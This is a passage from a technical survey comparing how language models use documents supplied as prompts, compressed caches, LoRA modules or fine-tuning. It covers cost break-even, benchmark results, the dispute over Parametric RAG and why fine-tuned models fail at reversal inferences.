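where an is the work of applying the weights to each token and bn² is the work of comparing tokens with one another. A tenfold shorter prompt reduces the first term tenfold and the second 100-fold. For Qwen3-8B, a is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations and b about 2.9 × 10⁵. Shortening a prompt from 12,000 to 1,200 tokens therefore saves a factor of about 12, and shortening one from 120,000 to 12,000 saves a factor of about 28. A stored cache avoids this processing altogether, since the model only has to attend to its entries while reading the question and writing the answer.

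Back and colleagues timed a whole session in which Llama-3.1-8B answered 30 questions about one long story. Putting the full story in the prompt for each question took the longest by far. Using a separate module for each chunk was faster in total when all the modules were already in GPU memory, even though the software had to merge three of them for every question. Loading the modules from disk each time was considerably slower.

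The session did not include the time to train the modules, and the full-prompt method reprocessed the story for every question. Speed also depended on a common attention optimisation in the software. With it switched off, the model took about twice as long to answer with a single module attached as without one, although the module adds little arithmetic. With it on, the model answered faster with the module than without it.

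### When preparation pays for itself

Let P be the cost of preparing a document, c₀ the cost of a query with the ordinary prompt and c₁ the cost of a query with the prepared version. Preparation pays for itself after

N = P/(c₀ − c₁)

queries, provided that the answers are equally good.

With *prompt caching*, the server stores the full KV cache after the first reading, which makes c₀ much smaller. The difference c₀ − c₁ is then mainly the extra time to load the larger cache.

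Suppose one GPU needs 7 seconds to process a 60,000-token document, each token takes as much cache memory as in Qwen3-8B, and caches load at 20 GiB per second. The full cache is 8.2 GiB and loads in 0.41 seconds, while a 20-fold compressed version loads in 0.02 seconds. Preparing the compressed cache therefore saves about 7 seconds per query without prompt caching and 0.39 seconds with it.

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cache in about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or about 14,400 GPU-seconds. Zweiger and colleagues measured the other preparation times below. The figures come from different models and GPUs, so they are only roughly comparable.

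| Preparation method | Cost (GPU-seconds) | Break-even without prompt caching (queries) | Break-even with prompt caching (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cache | 14,400 | about 2,060 | about 37,000 |
| Attention matching, most thorough | 716 | 103 | about 1,840 |
| Attention matching, fastest | 15 | 3 | 39 |

If a lawyer asks ten questions about a contract and the server would otherwise reread it each time, the contract is worth compressing with the fastest method. Training a cache makes sense for something like a product manual that thousands of customers ask about. Even then, prompt caching saves most of the same time with almost no preparation.

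The table leaves out the benefit of fitting more users on each GPU, which prompt caching does not provide, so a busy service could break even much sooner than the last column shows. Preparation can also cost less than its GPU time implies, because a company can train caches at night on otherwise idle machines.

A generated adapter takes less than a second to prepare, and it can save more time than that on the first long query. But someone has to train the hypernetwork first, so each document's preparation time should include a share of the training time, divided among all the documents the hypernetwork will ever process.

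### Changing and deleting documents

A trained cache is worthwhile only if the document gets more queries between changes than the break-even number. If the contract in the example changed every day, the cache would need more than 2,000 queries a day to be worthwhile without prompt caching. RAG takes much less work to update, since the software only has to replace the changed chunks and recompute their vectors. With prompt caching, the model has to process the new version once, starting from the first change if the earlier text is still cached.

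If each document has its own cache or module, a developer can replace one and keep the rest, but a single cache for the whole collection has to be retrained after any change. Hardalov and colleagues found that a single shared cache was also less accurate, scoring at most 14.1% on the earnings reports, compared with 45.0% for separate caches compressed 20-fold.

Deleting a whole document is simple when it has its own file, although the questions and answers written for training contain the same information and must be deleted too. Removing one detail is harder. A hospital can find and delete a patient's address in the text of a record, but it can't find the address by inspecting the numbers in a trained cache. Hardalov and colleagues warn that it is unclear how much confidential information someone could extract from such a cache. It is safest to correct the text and prepare it again. Once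 a sleep phase has moved information into the model's shared weights, there is no separate file to delete.

Replacing the model also means remaking the caches and adapters, because they only work with the model they were made for, while plain text works with any model. The hypernetwork in *Internalizer* reduces part of this work by using the same core for different models, with only thin input and output layers specific to each, but a company that switched models would still have to generate a new adapter for every document.

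## Which method answers best with the same model and the same documents?

The break-even figures above assume that a model answers as well from a prepared document as from the document's full text. Experiments with the same model and documents show that whether it does depends on the method. When the model is given the right document, the best compressed caches come close to the full text, while LoRA modules usually fall short. The differences are much larger when a search supplies several documents.

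### Early tests of retrieval against training

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, ran one of the first direct comparisons. They collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after their three models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from the passages. The researchers either gave each model passages found by an embedding search or continued its pretraining on the same text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

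| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Training on the passages | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Training with ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Training with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Retrieval beat training by at least 19 points on every model. Accuracy rose with each added paraphrase, as expected from the experiments with invented biographies. But retrieval worked better with the original weights than with the trained ones, so training apparently made the models worse at using text in the prompt.

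Ovadia and colleagues also tested the models on exam questions in five subjects they partly knew already, such as anatomy and astronomy. Retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 combinations of subject, model and prompt format, though by smaller margins. Some of that advantage came from tuning the number of passages retrieved per question. The researchers tried one to five, and their main results use whichever number worked best in each case. For Mistral on astronomy, retrieval scored 67.8% with the best number of passages and 65.1% with the worst, the same as the trained model.

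Retrieval and fine-tuning were tested with the same models and the same source text, so the comparison is fair in those respects. It still favored retrieval, because every question about current events had a passage that answered it directly, and because the researchers fine-tuned only on raw or paraphrased text. They did not test LoRA or training on questions and answers.

Yang and colleagues did train on questions and answers, and this beat retrieval. As described earlier, Mistral scored 81.3% with training and 65.4% with retrieval. The gap was similar for Llama 2 7B (83.2% against 67.2%) and its instruction-tuned version (88.4% against 75.3%). The questions came from descriptions of 2024 events, split into 200-token chunks. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions about every chunk, and each question required combining several facts. Yang and colleagues trained the models on DeepSeek's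 questions and tested them on GPT-4's, so the training and test questions covered the same short passages.

Practice of this kind is a legitimate way to fine-tune on a target, but the models probably did not learn mainly facts about 2024. The same training also raised Mistral's accuracy on physics questions in QASC, an older set of school-science questions with eight options each, from 35.4% to 80.6%, while retrieval reached 63.4%. The facts in QASC were not new, so much of the gain there probably came from learning to recognise a correct option.

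The LoRA settings also make it unlikely that the model memorised many facts. Yang and colleagues trained only two of the matrices in each attention layer, and Kaplan and colleagues found that training attention layers alone taught a model just 1% of its new facts. Testing the model on events it had seen no practice questions about would separate knowledge of the events from skill at answering test questions.

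The settings also disadvantaged training on raw text because they cut training sequences to 300 tokens. The articles came in 1,000-token chunks, so the models may never have seen most of the text. Mistral's score of 32.0% after this training is therefore weak evidence against continued pretraining.

### The same training data for every method

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues removed most of these differences. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote questions about the documents in five collections, and the backbone, Qwen3-8B, answered them with the text in its prompt. This gave 40,000 examples per collection. The four trained methods learned from these examples by distillation: a trained cache, LoRA at rank 64, full fine-tuning and *MLP adapters*, which are small extra networks inserted into each layer. Attention matching needed no such examples.

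The table gives scores averaged over three runs in which the experimenters supplied the gold document. Both kinds of cache were half the size of the original. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for research papers, where they measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Method | Patient records | Stories and articles | Research papers | Earnings reports | Technical support | Average |
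|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Full text in the prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Attention matching | 87.7 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Trained cache | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| MLP adapters | 74.8 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 72.5 | 62.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

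Attention matching ranks above the trained cache only because the compression is mild. At 20-fold compression, attention matching's score on earnings reports fell from 66.4 to 19.3. At 100-fold compression, it scored 46.5 on patient records, while the trained cache still scored 77.3.

LoRA's disadvantage depends heavily on the documents. It did as well as the full text on technical-support notes but trailed by 18 points on earnings reports, where the model has to recall exact figures from tables and put them into a formula. A shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation, because each earnings report had about 105 examples and each support note only about 80. Larger LoRA modules did not close the gap either, since scores stopped improving beyond a certain size.

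Full fine-tuning can change the most weights, but it had the lowest average score. It fell furthest behind on research papers and earnings reports, where the scoring penalises badly formed answers. It tied for the highest score on support questions, where another model judged whether the answer was factually right. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues connect this pattern to forgetting, in which the model learned about the documents but became worse at following instructions about answer format.

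LoRA's score also depended on the training objective. Training on the teacher's written answers instead of its full probabilities lowered the average score from 64.6 to 60.9. The drop was largest on earnings reports, at almost 8 points.

This is the fairest of the comparisons covered here, but the ranking changed when the researchers repeated the gold-document test on Gemma-3-12B with the same protocol. The full text scored 68.9, attention matching 65.2 and LoRA 50.8, while the trained caches dropped to 37.3. Eyuboglu and colleagues had trained caches successfully on Llama models, so the method can work on models other than Qwen. It may need separate tuning for each model, which would add work for a developer.

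### When the search returns several documents

The researchers next used an embedding search to choose the documents. They loaded all the retrieved caches together and averaged the retrieved LoRA modules into a single update. They also trained one LoRA module on the whole collection, so that module needed no search.

| What the model uses | Technical support | Earnings reports |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 21.1 | 2.9 |
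| LoRA module for the gold document | 74.3 | 49.0 |
| LoRA module for the top search result | 57.4 | 34.5 |
| Average of the modules for the top three results | 23.5 | 4.9 |
| One module trained on all documents | 40.0 | 13.0 |

Going from one module to three removed almost all the benefit. With three, the model scored only about two points higher than with no document. At least two of the three modules were usually distractors, and averaging the modules cut the strength of the useful one to a third. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tried three more elaborate ways of merging five modules, and all scored between 5.0 and 5.1 on earnings reports. Making the modules larger did not help. The single module trained on all documents did better than merging but scored far below the module for the right document.

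On stories and articles, the score fell more slowly, from 70.8 with one result to 44.2 with ten. One reason is that several search results often came from the same long story. The top three results came from an average of 1.4 different stories, whereas on support notes they came from 3.0 different notes, so there were fewer modules to merge for stories. Even so, the score with ten results was about the same as the model's score from the question alone.

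Caches from attention matching also combined badly. Their score on support questions fell from 65.4 with one result to 26.4 with ten. Trained caches scored about the same on those questions with one result (70.7) as with ten (70.9). On patient records, their score rose from 70.8 to 83.2. They were the only prepared form of a document that kept up with ordinary retrieved text.

But the trained caches had an advantage, because the researchers trained them for this test with other documents' caches as distractors, as Hardalov and colleagues had done. The LoRA modules had no comparable training. Charakorn and colleagues trained a hypernetwork on modules that it added together, and its modules could be combined in at least a simple test. The results show that separately trained LoRA modules don't merge well, but they don't show how well modules trained for merging would do.

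### What the model loses

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tested forgetting by attaching a module or cache for one document and giving the model unrelated tasks. LoRA and attention matching left Qwen's scores unchanged at every size. Trained caches lowered them by 6% on average, mostly because of programming, where the score fell by 16 points at high compression. The widest MLP adapters cut the school mathematics score from about 92 to about 60, and full fine-tuning also caused severe forgetting.

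Gemma lost much more when a trained cache was loaded:

| Task | Original Gemma-3-12B | With a trained cache |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 88.7 | 36.1 |
| Programming | 83.5 | 54.4 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 39.2 |
| General knowledge | 72.6 | 56.9 |

A trained cache leaves the weights unchanged, so this loss disappears once the server unloads the cache. The loss still matters for questions that combine the document with another ability, such as a calculation based on an earnings report. It also probably explains much of the poor result on Gemma, because a model that no longer follows instructions reliably will give bad answers about any document. Compression does not seem to be the cause, since attention matching produces caches of the same size without the damage. The researchers suggest starting the training from a cache made by attention matching.

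LoRA's good result here does not necessarily contradict that of Kaplan and colleagues, whose LoRA-trained models forgot familiar facts, because the two tests measured different losses. A LoRA module can leave a model's arithmetic intact and still make the model confuse two companies with similar names. Kaplan and colleagues asked about old facts that resembled the thousands of new ones. Here, each module held one document, and the tests covered general abilities.

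### Using a module and the text together

A developer can also attach a module and put the text in the prompt. Back and colleagues tested this combination on four models with two sets of questions about long texts. In NarrativeQA, the model writes answers to questions about books and film scripts. These are scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. QuALITY is multiple choice with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

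They trained either one LoRA module per text or one per chunk. With chunk modules, they used a search to pick the best three and merged them with TIES, which discards small or conflicting changes before averaging.

| Questions and backbone | Question only | One LoRA module | Retrieved passages | Full text | Full text and three chunk modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 9.1 | 23.8 | 21.9 | 24.5 | 26.4 |
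| NarrativeQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 13.3 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 27.3 | 29.2 |
| NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 38.8 |
| NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 25.8 | 31.2 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| QuALITY, Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8 | 29.9 | 26.1 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| QuALITY, Qwen3-1.7B | 26.4 | 33.2 | 43.4 | 46.8 | 56.5 |
| QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 42.4 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 69.2 |
| QuALITY, Qwen3-8B | 26.1 | 44.1 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 |

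Adding the three chunk modules to the full text improved on the text alone in seven of the eight rows. The combination also beat the modules alone in every row. A single module for the whole text was less dependable as an addition, helping in four rows and hurting in the other four. With Qwen3-8B on QuALITY, it lowered the score from 72.9 to 67.5. (The published scores for a single module with retrieved passages on QuALITY are identical to those for the module alone on all four backbones, which looks like a copying error.)

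The 1-billion-parameter Llama gained almost nothing from having the whole story in its prompt on QuALITY, where it scored 26.0. LoRA did slightly better, at 29.9, but both scores are close to guessing. Access to a document helps only if the model can read it well enough to answer. The same model gained 15 points from the text on NarrativeQA. Some of that gain may come from shorter answers, because ROUGE-L gives a low score to a correct answer surrounded by extra words.

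LoRA scores depend heavily on how the model is trained and tested, as a comparison of this study with the previous one shows. Both groups tested Qwen3-8B on questions about 115 QuALITY texts, but LoRA scored 44.1 in one study and 73.7 in the other. That difference is more than three times the 8.8 points between LoRA and the full text in the second study. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues, who got the higher score, distilled the teacher's probabilities and let the model write up to 4,096 tokens before answering. Their scores without a document were also higher, 43.6 against 26.1, so better training explains only part of the difference.

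When the full text is already in the prompt, a module adds no facts, so the reason it would help is unclear. Back and colleagues suggest that merged modules help the model connect distant parts of a story. Alternatively, training on questions and answers may teach the model how to answer this kind of question. Testing a module trained on unrelated documents would help distinguish the two explanations, and researchers have run a similar control in the dispute over Parametric RAG.

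### The dispute over Parametric RAG

In experiments by Su and colleagues, LoRA modules for the retrieved documents often scored higher than the text of the same documents. They used a keyword search to find three Wikipedia passages for each question and tested three base models on four question sets. With Llama-3-8B, the modules scored higher than text on all four. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles, the scores were 22.8 with text, 35.6 with modules and 45.6 with both. But with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the modules scored lower than text on two of the four sets.

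These numbers are F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of the answer's words that match the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues that F1 scoring favours the modules because they make answers shorter. In its example, the question is what a singer fractured in an accident, and the reference answer is "her nose". The model with modules gives exactly that and scores 1. The model with text answers "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth". Recall is 1, but only two of the ten words match, so F1 is 2 × 0.2/1.2 ≈ 0.33. A model with no document wrongly answers with a full sentence about a fractured ankle and scores 0.22. The long correct answer therefore scores much closer to the wrong answer than to the short correct one.

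An experiment by Su and colleagues supports the objection. They started each module's training from a module already trained on 600 questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets. With Llama-3-8B, this raised the score on HotpotQA from 35.6 to 45.0 and on ComplexWebQuestions from 45.4 to 55.9. Although the practice questions were not specifically about the retrieved documents, the gains were about as large as the modules' original lead over text, which was 12.8 points on HotpotQA and 10.0 on ComplexWebQuestions.

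In the reply, the researchers rescored the methods by having a larger model judge whether each answer contained the right information. People also checked 300 of the answers, and the judge agreed with them on 96.7%. The researchers removed worked examples from the prompts and the training data and reran the four Wikipedia question sets. They also wrote 600 questions about news articles from 2025, which the models could not have seen in pretraining, and supplied the gold passages for these questions. The table gives the percentage of answers judged correct.

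| Questions and backbone | Question only | Text | Modules | Text and modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.0 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 30.6 |
| Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 27.1 |
| Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| News, Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5 | 64.2 | 13.5 | 71.2 |
| News, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2 | 64.0 | 9.2 | 70.3 |
| News, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 69.8 | 20.3 | 77.2 |

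On Wikipedia, the modules now scored lower than text on the two small models but slightly higher on the larger one. On the news, text scored higher by about 50 points or more. This seems to confirm Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues' objection that the modules had been reviving knowledge from pretraining.

Search quality is another likely explanation for the difference. The modules added 2 to 5 points to the question-only score on both kinds of material, while text added 3 to 6 points on Wikipedia and more than 50 on the news. The Wikipedia test relied on a keyword search, while the news test supplied the right passages. When the researchers supplied gold Wikipedia passages for HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.3 with text and 32.3 with modules. Text therefore also scores much higher on familiar material if the search works, and the original Wikipedia results were close largely because the retrieved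 text helped so little.

The modules' poor results on the news are convincing evidence against Parametric RAG as published, but weaker evidence that LoRA in general can't store an article. Su and colleagues used rank 2, with one rewrite and three question-answer pairs per document. By their formula, that makes three training sequences, each seen once. The reply kept these settings. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues used rank 64, dozens of examples per document and up to 20 passes, and their modules matched the text on support questions.

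Modules generated by DyPRAG's hypernetwork did even worse. On the news, they gave no significant improvement over giving the model the question alone. The generated weights were almost identical for related and unrelated passages, which suggests that the hypernetwork had learned a general way of answering questions and made little use of the document.

That leaves the benefit of combining text and modules, which both sides report. To test whether it comes from knowledge of the document, the reply trained one general module on 400 examples drawn from many documents. The researchers then compared it with the document modules, using gold passages in the prompt:

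| Questions and backbone | Text alone | Text and the general module | Text and the document modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.3 | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 63.7 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.7 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3 | 73.0 | 80.7 |

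The researchers conclude that the gains come mainly from document knowledge. This conclusion fits the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the general module accounted for less than half of the gain on HotpotQA and none on 2WikiMultihopQA. It fits the small models less well, because on 2WikiMultihopQA the general module did almost as well as the document modules with Llama and clearly better with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

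Another of their tests also suggests that the gain doesn't come only from the content of the documents. They replaced all three retrieved passages with random ones, both in the prompt and in the modules, and the combination of text and modules still beat text alone, even though nothing in those modules could have helped with the facts. A developer who sees a gain from adding document modules should therefore check whether one general module, trained once, gives most of it.

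### Adapting to a user

The target can also be a person. The model then often has to match that person's habits, such as how they word an email or rate a product, and training might seem better suited to this than to storing facts. Salemi and Zamani (2024) tested this in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, using LaMP, a benchmark with three classification tasks and four writing tasks. Each user has a profile of past material. Retrieval adds the relevant entries to the prompt, such as earlier product reviews with the scores the user gave. Fine-tuning trains a separate LoRA module on each profile. Both methods use only that user's data.

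Compared with a model that had no profile, retrieval improved results by an average of 14.92%, LoRA by 1.07% and the two together by 15.98%. LoRA therefore added about one percentage point whether or not the model also had retrieved examples. Both methods used the same profiles, which makes the comparison reasonably fair, but an average over seven tasks with different scoring can hide large differences between tasks.

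One such difference was that LoRA helped most with email subject lines, the only task with a private dataset. Salemi and Zamani suggest that training adds more when the material is unlikely to have been in the pretraining data, but one private task is weak evidence for this. They have stronger evidence that profile size matters, since LoRA's gains increased with the amount of data per user. If a new user has three saved emails, a retriever can use them immediately, but they are very little data for training LoRA.

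## Why do models miss inferences after fine-tuning that they draw from context?

Most tests comparing retrieval with fine-tuning use questions whose answers a document states outright. People also ask questions whose answers have to be inferred from the document. Suppose the analyst's company fine-tunes a model on its glossary, which contains the line "Status 4 means cancelled". To leave cancelled orders out of a query, the model has to get from "cancelled" to 4, the reverse of the order in the glossary. A current model does this easily with the line in its prompt. If it has been fine-tuned on the line instead, it may fail, even if it can complete "Status 4 means" correctly.

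### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and measured it with invented celebrities. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of" a certain film, and 30 others that put the description first. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

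The table shows the percentage of answers that the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got exactly right. The last column is for the original model, with the sentence and three worked examples in its prompt.

| Order of the fact | Fine-tuned, question in the same order | Fine-tuned, question in reverse | Fact in the prompt, question in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
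| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

At all four model sizes, the fine-tuned models that were given a description assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training data. Training on more facts and paraphrases did not help, and neither did any of the training settings that Berglund and colleagues tried.

A similar pattern appears in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked who her son is. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI can check the order in which the names appeared in GPT-4's training data, and the company may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals.

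### Why one direction doesn't teach the other

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the probability of "Bob" after "Alice's husband is". Probability theory ties this to the other direction, since

p(Alice | Bob) = p(Bob | Alice) · p(Alice) / p(Bob).

A language model produces each side from its weights instead of calculating one from the other, and nothing in training forces the two to agree.

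The matrix W that served as a simplified memory in the account of forgetting shows what happens instead. Leaving the relation aside, let k stand for the name in the question and u for the name in the answer. With η and ū as before, one training step on the sentence adds

ΔW = η(u_Bob − ū)k_Aliceᵀ,

so when someone asks about Bob's wife, the output changes by

ΔW k_Bob = η(u_Bob − ū)(k_Alice · k_Bob).

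If the two names have unrelated vectors, the dot product is zero and the step doesn't change the answer. If the dot product is positive, the step pushes the answer towards "Bob", which is wrong. The matrix needs a term u_Alice k_Bobᵀ to produce "Alice", and training adds that term only when the model has to predict "Alice" from "Bob".

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. After training in only one direction, the model gives the correct wife the same score as every other wife in the data. This matches the GPT-3 result, although GPT-3 is far more complicated than the model in the proof.

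When the sentence is in the prompt, the model does not depend on such a link. The question comes after both names, so the model has already computed keys and values for them. "Bob" in the question can match "Bob" in the sentence, and the vector at that position already contains information about Alice because her name came first. Attention can then bring "Alice" into the answer.

Correctly reversing a fact changes the relation as well as the order of the names, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, so a model might fail because it never learned that "husband" and "wife" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on invented families. Given only "A is the father of B", the best models correctly answered more than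 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?", although no training sentence about that pair contained the word "son". Accuracy dropped substantially when the question contained B and the answer was A. The models had learned what the relations mean but could not use them to recall names in the opposite order from the training text.

Training a model to predict the name that comes first in a sentence helps with reversals. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns partly by filling gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, got part of this benefit with Gemma-3 4B, an ordinary left-to-right model, by showing it each sentence twice, first with some words hidden and then in full. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on reversals near zero,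 while this method reached 45.0% on the invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When they never hid the first name, so the model could copy it, accuracy fell to 0%.

Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reversal as two separate facts. In Gemma, the vectors for a fact and its reversal were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts.

Ma and colleagues found a simpler method. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples and added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which contain no new information about who married whom. Accuracy on reversals rose from about zero to about 50%. If the model resolves "Alice's husband" to Bob while processing the added sentence, the sentence trains it to get from Bob to Alice. But accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers and only 10% for names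 three tokens long, so the method would probably help little with a typical product name.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Berglund and colleagues put one fact at a time in the prompt, which made the task easier because the model didn't have to find the right fact among many. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a whole training set, either as its prompt or as fine-tuning data, and checked whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the other options. They invented the facts, mostly using nonsense words, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

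On the invented celebrities, the model scored nearly 100% with the facts in its prompt and near zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%, but the fine-tuned model did worse because it always preferred names that had been answers during training. The near-zero score therefore reflects both a missed inference and a bias towards wrong names, so it exaggerates how much fine-tuning harmed the model's knowledge of these people.

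The gap between context and fine-tuning was smaller on 100 nonsense comparisons. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to prefer "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the opposite. The nonsense words seem to be part of the reason, because replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also considerably lowered the model's in-context score. With ordinary business documents, the advantage of context could well be larger.

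Another test used syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two statements. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it follows that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did better than chance, perhaps because some conclusions can be guessed from word associations in the premises. That shortcut doesn't work for most forms of syllogism, and the model did much better with the premises in its prompt.

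Real documents contain many connected facts, so Lampinen and colleagues also built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with a realistic structure but nonsense names, and spread its facts over 2,200 short articles. The fine-tuned model scored above chance even on reversals, because a model can use other facts to infer the answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to connect eagles with birds, whichever direction the articles state that connection in. Putting the articles in context still worked moderately better than fine-tuning.

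The hardest questions were about categories for which the training set gave only the parent category. The model was told only that "gruds" are "abmes" (in effect, that dogs are mammals) and had to infer everything else about gruds. It did badly after fine-tuning, and context barely helped. But the prompt may have lacked some necessary facts. For the largest datasets, the researchers included only a random eighth of the documents because the model did worse with longer prompts.

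Drawing inferences from context also requires a capable model. On some of the tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

### Training on inferences drawn in context

A model that can draw an inference from its prompt can also write it down as training data. Lampinen and colleagues used two prompts to do this. The first gave the model a single sentence and asked for rephrasings and anything that followed from it, with reversals among the examples. The second gave it the full training set and one document from that set, and asked for every consequence of combining the two. For example, the model can add that gruds are warm-blooded by combining an article that classifies gruds as a type of abmes with another that describes abmes as warm-blooded. The researchers then fine-tuned on both the original documents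 and the inferences.

This brought the fine-tuned model close to the maximum score on the questions about celebrities. It also did better than a model with the documents in its prompt on the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the questions about the hierarchy.

The added sentences help, even though the documents already imply everything in them, because the model does the reasoning ahead of time. In these tests, a model answering from a long prompt had to find two relevant sentences among thousands and combine them without first writing out any reasoning. While preparing the training data, it could concentrate on one document at a time and reason at length. After fine-tuning, it could recall the conclusion in one step. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may also have helped by making the nonsense words more familiar.

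However, the developer has to anticipate what people will ask. The first prompt included a request for reversals, which were also on the test. The work of combining facts also grows quickly, since 1,000 facts form almost 500,000 pairs. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, avoid generating inferences by also training on each text backwards, with names kept intact, which doubles the training text. Models trained this way also did better on standard tasks than ordinary models trained on the same data, but the reversed text adds no conclusions that combine separate facts.

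In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented facts and added inferences to the training data for only one set. The added inferences helped only with that set. On the other, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. It had learned extra facts but not how to make such inferences itself.

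### Reasoning from facts in the weights

Chaudhry and colleagues then tried training the fine-tuned model to reason in writing before it answered. They rewarded correct answers about one set of facts and left a second set out of this training. On syllogisms, the model did about as well as one with the entire training set in its prompt, and the improvement carried over to the second set. Once the model writes down a fact it has recalled, that fact is part of its context, so the model can combine it with the next one as if both had been in the prompt.

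Reasoning helped much less when the model could reach the answer only by reversing a single fact. On the celebrity questions, ordinary fine-tuning produced no correct reversals, even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model found some by going through names it remembered and recalling each person's description, since it had learned the facts in that order. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it considered an architect, a hoverboard racer, the first person on Mars and more than a dozen others. It still usually failed on a single attempt with only 120 names, so the method would not work for a list of 50,000 customers.

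Another option is to change the network. In an ordinary transformer, the layers that store the second fact of a chain may come before the layer where the first fact becomes available. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore runs the same layers repeatedly. On chains of two real facts written in ordinary language, small models with this design scored between 62% and 66% on the hardest test split. A developer cannot add this design to a finished model with a short fine-tuning run.

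### Retrieved text as a second memory

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats all these failures as cases of a more general failure. The title comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty. When the rats later became hungry, they went straight to the food they had passed, so they had learned something they had no use for at the time. The paper argues that neural networks mostly fail to learn such things when their weights are trained.

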